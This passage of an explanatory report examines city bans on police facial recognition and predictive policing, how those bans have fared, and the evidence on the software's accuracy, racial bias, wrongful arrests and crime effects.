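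The same protests helped bring about the first ban on predictive policing, in Santa Cruz, a California city of about 60,000. PredPol, whose software Los Angeles dropped in 2020, was based there. Santa Cruz police began testing PredPol's software in 2011, and a new police chief stopped using it in 2017. In June 2020, the city council voted unanimously to ban predictive policing and facial recognition. The ACLU of Northern California and the EFF supported the ban.

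The Santa Cruz council can still authorize a system if peer-reviewed research shows that it won't perpetuate bias, a condition PredPol itself said it supported. As in San Francisco, the ban changed little for the police, since they had stopped using the software three years earlier.

### Does Ford deserve the credit it claims?

In its January 2021 strategy sheet, the Ford Foundation wrote that the Table's collaboration "has resulted in" several changes, including "city and state bans on facial recognition technology". It did not name a city or state, or explain what the Table had done to win a ban.

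*Lessons from the Table*, the Ford Foundation's 2019 account of the Table, is more specific. The only victory over facial recognition it describes is a halt to searches of driver's license photos in Vermont. Even there, much of the credit belongs to the ACLU of Vermont, which obtained the records that exposed the searches. The state's attorney general suspended the searches in 2017, and a 2004 state law already barred the motor vehicles department from identifying people this way.

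The absence of any city ban from the 2019 account is weak evidence against the claim, because the latest event it mentions is from March 2019 and Ford may have finished writing before San Francisco voted. Ford's doubts about the Table as a campaigning body are better evidence. Ford thought it unrealistic for the whole group to run a campaign, and wrote that the Table was probably the wrong place for a topic "already well served by other coalitions". The Bay Area had such a coalition.

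It is more plausible that the work of Ford's grantees gave local campaigners better arguments and better-known allies. The Ford Foundation described the Table's members as "all Ford grantees", and some of them helped win the San Francisco ban. The Table also had a working group on facial recognition in 2018 and 2019, and one of its members, the Georgetown center, had produced the 2016 study, partly paid for by Ford, that made police use of the technology a national issue. But Garvie and colleagues had proposed regulating police searches, and the cities went further.

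Ford's largest recorded grant to the ACLU Foundation, $8 million from the Social Bond, can't have contributed to the early bans because Ford approved it in October 2020, after San Francisco, Oakland, Boston and Portland had passed theirs.

Ford was one of several funders. The MacArthur Foundation gave the Georgetown center $34,000 in 2017 for a report on scanning the faces of airline passengers, $10,000 in 2018 for its conference on the surveillance of minorities, and $450,000 in 2025. Some of the most effective local groups needed very little money because volunteers did the work.

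Better evidence could come from grantees' records. Time records could show whether staff whose salaries Ford helped to pay had worked on a particular ordinance, and emails could show whether the Table's consultants supplied any of its wording. A stronger test would compare similar cities. If bans passed more often where a local group had recently won a Ford grant than where one had applied and just missed out, the money probably made a difference. Ford does not appear to have published such a study, and until it does, "resulted in" is too strong a claim.

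### How the bans have fared

San Francisco's ban is still in the city's code, with changes. The original wording, taken literally, outlawed city-issued phones that unlock by face, so in December 2019 the supervisors let departments keep devices with built-in facial recognition as long as they don't use that feature. The San Francisco Administrative Code now applies the ban to facial recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device".

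That wording matters because police have been asking other agencies to run facial recognition searches for them. A *Washington Post* investigation from May 2024 found such requests in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. FindBiometrics' *Police Circumvent FRT Bans by Asking Neighbors for Help* reports that San Francisco's police had made at least five requests since 2019, none of which produced a match, and Austin's at least 13 since 2020. "Police are using it but not saying they are using it," said Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney.

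Whether San Francisco's police broke the law is less clear than the coverage suggests. The amended ban may not cover the search if another agency ran it on its own software. But the next subsection excuses a department for receiving results only if it did not "request or solicit" them, so the supervisors presumably meant to forbid asking for a search. The Berkeley Municipal Code avoids this ambiguity by making it a violation to "request" facial recognition or its results.

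San Francisco's oversight rules became much weaker in April 2024, the month before the *Post*'s report. Previously, the police needed the supervisors' approval before using a new surveillance technology. Proposition E, which voters approved that March, lets the police use one for a year before submitting a policy to the supervisors, and keep using it after that unless the supervisors vote against the policy.

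Proposition E may also have opened a gap in the ban. SFist (2024) reported that the measure allows police drones with facial recognition. One clause lets the city exempt police drones and cameras from the whole surveillance chapter, which includes the ban, but the ban begins by overriding the rest of the chapter, so it is arguable whether the exemption applies to it. Bultman (2026) reported in *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* that in July 2026 the supervisors were due to consider a further cut in oversight.

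Other places have gone back further:

- **New Orleans** banned facial recognition in December 2020, then in 2022 let police use it to investigate violent crimes. Police went around the remaining limits by taking live alerts from a private camera network. They said they would suspend the practice shortly before the *Post* exposed it in 2025, according to The Marshall Project (2025). Supporters credited the cameras with helping to bring down crime.
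- **Virginia** barred local police from using the technology without the legislature's permission in 2021. A year later the legislature gave permission, on conditions that included an accuracy test for the software.
- **California** forbade facial recognition in police body cameras for three years from January 2020. The law expired at the start of 2023, and the legislature did not renew it.

No official register of the bans exists, and any count depends on whether it includes temporary and partial ones. Reuters found that about two dozen state and local governments passed laws restricting facial recognition from 2019 through 2021. In 2026, New York's Ban the Scan coalition still cited Boston, San Francisco, Portland and Minneapolis as cities with bans. Cities seem to have rarely repealed their bans outright. Exceptions, and searches that other agencies run for police, have weakened the bans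 more than repeals have, and they are harder for the public to see. The Markup had already reported in January 2021 that police thought the bans left them room to use the technology.

Much of the recent local campaigning has been about license plate readers instead. In November 2026, San Diego's council voted to remove its plate readers and "smart streetlights" after several members changed their minds (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026, *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*).

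### Why city bans don't stop federal agents

A city can give orders to its own police, but the Constitution's supremacy clause bars states and cities from regulating how federal agencies do their work. The Supreme Court has applied this principle since *McCulloch v. Maryland* in 1819. A city may refuse to run searches for federal agents or share its cameras with them, but it can't stop them from running their own face searches on its streets.

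The Minneapolis council banned city use of facial recognition in February 2021, but the ban didn't apply to the thousands of immigration agents the Trump administration sent to the area in the winter of 2025–26. The agents brought Mobile Fortify, a phone app that photographs a person's face and searches for it in federal databases, which include pictures taken of travelers at the border.

The agents also scanned people they did not suspect of being in the country illegally. Nicole Cleland, a US citizen who had been following agents' vehicles as a volunteer observer in January 2026, said in a court declaration that an agent had used Cleland's name and mentioned facial recognition. Within days, the government had revoked Cleland's membership in a trusted-traveler program. The software apparently identified Cleland correctly, so the objection to its use here is purely about privacy.

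### New York's bill on businesses

New York's campaigners want to ban businesses' use of facial recognition, which most city bans do not cover. A city council bill, Intro 0213, would bar stores, arenas and other businesses open to the public from identifying customers by their faces, voices, fingerprints, irises or way of walking. Businesses could not sell or share such data, and customers could sue for up to $5,000 for each intentional or reckless violation.

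The main target is Madison Square Garden, whose owner, James Dolan, has used facial recognition to keep out lawyers from firms that are suing the company. When a mother came to Radio City Music Hall, another Dolan venue, with a Girl Scout troop, staff turned her away because of where she worked. This summer the news site 404 Media reported that files hacked from the Garden included a three-page dossier on Evan Greer, the director of Fight for the Future, according to *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* (Lane, 2026). A Garden spokesperson replied that people have always recognized each other's faces and that the process is now electronic.

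Councilmember Shahana Hanif, the bill's sponsor, argues that face data collected by businesses could end up with immigration authorities, but concedes that this is theoretical. A law on businesses could reduce that risk by preventing some of the data from being collected, which a ban on city agencies can't do. The bill wouldn't restrict the police, but a separate state bill would.

By August 2026, 28 of the council's 51 members had co-sponsored Intro 0213, the facial recognition bill, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration had backed it. The bill also needed the support of Speaker Julie Menin, who had not backed it. Mamdani personally endorsed the bill in a *WIRED* interview, and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project welcomed his endorsement on November 5. On November 13, the council banned surveillance pricing, in which companies use personal data to set what each customer pays,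 but the group was still urging the council to pass Intro 0213.

S.T.O.P. sits on the steering committee of the coalition behind the bill, along with the New York Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International, Fight for the Future and others, according to Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*. There is no sign that S.T.O.P. has received a Ford grant, though it may have. Its known funders include the Open Society Foundations, which gave it $245,000, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *A Quarter Million Dollar Milestone* (2020), and the Ms. Foundation, according to Murillo's *Grantee Partner Spotlight* (2024). Ford's clearest link to the campaign is through Fight for the Future, which helped organize the August rally for the bill. That group's last listed Ford grant, for general support, ended six weeks before the rally.

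## Does the evidence support the case against these technologies?

The evidence supports much of the case against facial recognition, although the best software makes far fewer mistakes than it did when the first cities banned it. Many programs still make false matches more often for some groups than for others, and police have arrested innocent people after false matches. Few good studies have tested whether the technology reduces crime. The evidence on predictive policing is more mixed, and some of the most favorable studies come from founders of a company that sold it.

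### Does the software make more mistakes with some groups?

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), one of the best-known studies of bias in face software, tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face is male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, which showed that software can do well overall and badly for one group. But the study did not test facial recognition, which identifies a particular person, so its figures can't be used to estimate how often police software picks the wrong person.

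That July, the ACLU of Northern California did test identification. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) described its trial of Rekognition, a program that Amazon was selling to police. The ACLU compared all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 mugshots, using the default settings, for $12.33, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots*. The software wrongly matched about 5 percent of the members. People of color made up about a fifth of Congress but nearly 40 percent of the false matches, which included six members of the Congressional Black Caucus.

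Amazon objected to the ACLU's confidence threshold, the score a pair of faces must reach before the software reports a match. The ACLU had used the default of 80 percent, while Amazon recommended at least 95 percent for police work and later 99 percent. Amazon said it had repeated the test at 99 percent, with a database of more than 850,000 faces, and found no false matches. The objection is fair if the question is how well Rekognition could perform, but police could use the default too, and an Oregon sheriff's office that was an Amazon customer said it didn't set a threshold at all. Amazon stopped selling the software to police in 2020.

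The best early evidence came from a 2019 study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that tests facial recognition software. NIST tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. When the algorithms compared one photo with another, many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and Black faces as for white ones. False matches were also more common among women, older people and children.

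The software industry pointed to the variation between algorithms. The Security Industry Association, a trade group, noted in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that NIST had found "undetectable" differences in false positives for identification software from six suppliers. This is good evidence that the bias is avoidable, but it is less reassuring to people in a city whose police use a different supplier or an old version.

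NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains why missed matches and false matches need different remedies. The software often misses a correct match because the photo is bad, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin, so better photography helps. False matches can happen even with excellent photos. They are more common in groups whose members the algorithm scores as more alike, which can happen if the developer trained it on too few of their faces. Some Chinese algorithms make few false matches between Chinese faces, which fits this explanation.

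### What do the latest tests show?

Leading facial recognition programs have become very good at finding a person who is in the database. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by the scientist who presents NIST's results, describes searches for Grother's own 2004 portrait in a gallery of 12 million other people. Algorithms ranked the portrait first, with a high score, even when the search photo showed Grother in full profile or was taken 17 years later.

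In NIST's July 2024 tests, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed the right person in 0.15 percent of searches, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French-owned supplier, announced that it had ranked first in every type of mugshot search, including one with 12 million identities. It also said it had cut its errors in searches of border photos by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry.

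Large differences between groups remain in some products. Grother reported that, at a single threshold, an algorithm the company Innovatrics submitted in 2023 falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, but 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or younger and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. This is only one algorithm, and newer ones may do better. The figures also come from comparing two photos rather than searching a database, where the effect depends on who is in the database and whom the police look for.

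Laboratory results can make police searches look more reliable than they are. NIST cautioned in its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) that its low error rates came from mostly excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. A police photo may instead come from a ceiling camera and show someone in a cap. Blur, bad lighting and an awkward angle can cause a search to miss the right match, and Grother's slides show that very low resolution can also produce a high similarity score for photos of two different people.

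The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and its system produced thousands of false matches. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how staff confronted customers and searched an 11-year-old girl because of these errors. Federal regulators found higher false-positive rates in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities, and barred the company from using the technology in stores for five years.

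### Why a small error rate can produce many wrong names

A search compares one face with everyone in a database, so even a tiny error rate can produce many false matches. If the software falsely matches two strangers at a rate of *f*, and the database holds *N* people, the expected number of false matches is *N* × *f*. The chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

Take a false match rate of one in a million and a database of 12 million mugshots:

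12,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 12 false matches per search

If the right person is in the database and the software finds them, they will be one of about 13 candidates. Otherwise, all the candidates will be wrong. To produce only one false match in every 100 searches, the software would need an error rate of about one in 1.2 billion.

The ACLU's test of Rekognition shows the same effect. It involved more than 13 million comparisons, so 28 false matches would be about one in 480,000. Yet the software matched one in every 19 members of Congress to someone else's mugshot.

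The formula doesn't fit every system. Some algorithms keep false matches roughly constant as the database grows. An agency can also reduce false matches by raising the similarity threshold, though the software will then miss more of the people it should find. But many police systems have no threshold and return a fixed number of candidates, however weak the resemblance.

Differences between groups add up in the same way. Grother gives the example of a database with 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The false match rate is one in 100,000 within the smaller group and one in 10 million within the larger, and the software never matches someone in one group to someone in the other. A thousand searches for people from each group would produce about 200 false matches in the smaller group and 8 in the larger.

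Police departments rely on officers to reject the wrong candidates, which is hard because the software picks people who look like the suspect. Grother notes that algorithms are far better than people at comparing photos of strangers, especially when the people are tired, untrained or in a hurry. People may still be better at ruling a candidate out, for instance by noticing a small mark that appears in only one of the photos.

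### How many people have police wrongly arrested?

By June 2026, the ACLU knew of 15 people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match (ACLU, *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition*, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists gave a lower count of nine or more in March.

Most of the known victims are Black. Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics* reported in August 2025 that nine of the ten cases then public involved Black people. More white people have since come forward, and the ACLU does not give an exact breakdown by race. The pattern fits NIST's findings on false matches, but it doesn't show how much of the disparity comes from the software. Police also hold more mugshots of Black people, and they choose which cases to run through the system.

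Police departments and suppliers can reasonably say that 15 wrongful arrests is a small number for a technology that police have used for many years. But nobody knows the rate, because there is no national record of searches. The number is also probably higher, since people may never learn that a search led police to them. New York's police department disputes that it has made false arrests because of facial recognition, though the city's Legal Aid Society says it knows of a man who spent a month in detention before his case was dismissed.

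Yu and Wessler's *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests Due to Police Reliance* lists the first 14 names on the ACLU's count and describes what the police overlooked. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man New York police were looking for. In at least seven cases, police put the software's match in a photo lineup and a witness picked it out. Such a lineup is a poor check because the software has already chosen someone who resembles the suspect, while the people in the other photos may look much less like the suspect.

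### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

In October 2018, someone stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Police had a grainy image from security video, and the Michigan State Police's software returned an old driver's license photo of Robert Williams, a Black man from a nearby suburb. A security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft picked Williams out of a photo lineup. In January 2020, officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

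The ACLU sued on his behalf in 2021. Under the settlement, reached in June 2024, Detroit paid $300,000 and accepted new rules:

- Police may not arrest someone solely because of a facial recognition result, or seek a warrant with only a match and a photo lineup.
- They may not put a match into a lineup unless they have independent evidence that links the person to the crime.
- They must train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of color.
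- They must audit cases since 2017 in which they used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant.

A court can enforce the agreement for four years. Indiana has since written a similar limit on arrest warrants into state law.

Courts have not always sided with the people arrested. In August 2025, a federal judge dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit, saying the officer had not immediately known of evidence that would have ruled her out (Insurance Journal, 2025). The carjacking victim had also picked Woodruff out of a lineup.

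More recently, in November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky reached the opposite result and let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue a detective who had allegedly relied only on a face recognition match to identify him as a check fraud suspect. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The case has not gone to trial, and the detective denies wrongdoing. Osorio is not among the 14 people Yu and Wessler list.

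### Do predictive policing programs work, and where do they send police?

The Markup, working with Gizmodo, published a study of PredPol in December 2021. Reporters had found the company's crime predictions on an unsecured server, and they compared 5.9 million of them, for 38 US police and sheriff's departments, with census data on the targeted neighborhoods. In most of these jurisdictions, the software made more predictions for neighborhoods with more Black and Latino residents and lower incomes. Some neighborhoods received more than 11,000 predictions in about three years, while many whiter and richer ones received very few.

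PredPol, which had renamed itself Geolitica earlier that year, objected that the study relied on reports "found on the internet", but did not deny that its software had produced them. Its main defense was that the software used crimes reported by victims rather than arrests, so officers' biases could not distort the forecasts. This argument is stronger for burglary, which victims often report, than for crimes that police mostly find themselves. Even so, some groups report crime more often than others, so victims' reports are an imperfect guide to where crime happens.

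The Markup also analyzed arrest data from the 11 departments that supplied it and found no strong link between the predictions and the number of arrests. This weakens the claim that the software led to more arrests in these neighborhoods, though it doesn't rule out more stops or closer surveillance.

In October 2023, The Markup, working with *WIRED*, published a second study, which tested whether the software's predictions came true. It examined 23,631 predictions made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 of them, under half a percent, matched a crime of the predicted type later reported at the predicted place and time. A police captain said the department had rarely used the predictions, so patrols probably hadn't prevented many of the predicted crimes.

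The result is strong evidence that the software could not predict where the next burglary would be, but it is a less complete test of whether the software could help plan patrols. Crime is rare on any one block on any one day, so even a useful forecast will usually be wrong. A better test is whether using the software works better than what police would have done without it.

Two experiments with the Los Angeles police compared predictive software with human analysts. In *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015), Mohler and colleagues had either an algorithm or an analyst choose patrol areas on randomly selected days. The algorithm predicted more of the crime that occurred, and patrols that followed it were associated with a 7.4 percent fall in crime. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler found no significant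 difference in the racial make-up of arrests between the two methods. Some of the researchers had founded PredPol, so independent replication would be valuable. The arrest comparison also can't show whether the analysts' choices were fair.

The Markup published both studies after Ford approved its September 2021 grant. The first appeared less than three months later, so the reporters must have done much of the work before the grant. Only the second was clearly done after it, and there is no public evidence that Ford asked for either study.

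### Does facial recognition help police reduce crime?

The US study most favorable to facial recognition is *Police Facial Recognition Applications and Violent Crime Control in U.S. Cities* (2024), by Johnson and colleagues. They followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 and compared changes in those that adopted the technology with changes in those that had not. Adoption was associated with lower rates of serious violence and homicide, and they found no sign that it widened racial gaps in arrests for violent crime.

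By contrast, *Facial Recognition Systems in Policing and Racial Disparities in Arrests* (2022), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found larger gaps between Black and white arrest rates where police used the technology. Both findings can be true, because the later study looked at violent crime and the earlier one at arrests more broadly. The later study better separates the technology's effect from existing differences between cities.

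Neither was an experiment. A city that buys facial recognition may also hire detectives or install cameras, which makes the effects difficult to separate. Good evidence on clearance rates, the share of crimes that police solve, seems to be even scarcer. Police can point to cases in which a search produced the first lead, but a list of successes doesn't show how many of those cases they would have solved anyway, or how often a bad match wasted their time.

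### The case for regulation over bans

Police and industry groups argue that facial recognition should be compared with other ways of finding suspects. Eyewitnesses also make mistakes, and without the software an investigator with only a photo may have to publish it and hope that someone recognizes the face. If officers treat a match as a lead and look for other evidence, a ban would give up useful leads in order to prevent errors that better police work could catch. In 2024, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine recommended that the federal government consider legislation and develop standards for the technology and for training its users, but did not call for a general ban.

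Many departments already tell officers to treat a match as a lead, which weakens this argument. According to Osorio's complaint, the policy in his case included that instruction. Wessler (2024) argues in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* that officers can follow the warning and still make things worse, because their next step is often a lineup that the match has already tainted.

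Detroit's rules deal with that problem directly, and a court can enforce them. All three Detroit arrests on the ACLU's list of 14 happened before the settlement. This is encouraging, but little time has passed since then, and there may be other cases that are not publicly known.

The case of Kimberlee Williams suggests that a rule about arrests can sometimes protect people better than a ban on searches. Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail for bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited. The police hadn't run the search that identified her. A bank investigator had emailed a photo to a national list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list had sent back her name. A ban like San Francisco's, which lets police accept results they didn't ask for, might not have helped her, but a rule requiring independent evidence before an arrest probably would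 have.

But rules like Detroit's only protect people from wrongful arrest. Addressing the privacy objection would take other limits, such as a warrant requirement or a ban on scanning crowds.

### What would better accuracy settle?

More accurate software would put fewer innocent people on candidate lists, and equal error rates would remove one reason Black people face a higher risk of wrongful arrest. Some errors would remain. About 0.7 percent of Americans are identical twins, whom the software often can't tell apart, and a blurred image may not contain enough detail to identify anyone.

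Accurate facial recognition would not fix the racial imbalance in mugshot databases or let a protester like Chris Wilson stay anonymous. It also would not change which neighborhoods have the most cameras or stop an officer from looking up a former partner. If police search mainly for Black suspects, software that makes no mistakes will still identify mainly Black people.

Evidence on predictive policing is similarly limited because developers usually judge a forecast by how well it matches later crime reports. A program can score well even if it misses crimes that people don't report. Police could partly address this by testing forecasts against surveys that ask about unreported crimes, though few cities have surveys detailed enough to check individual blocks.
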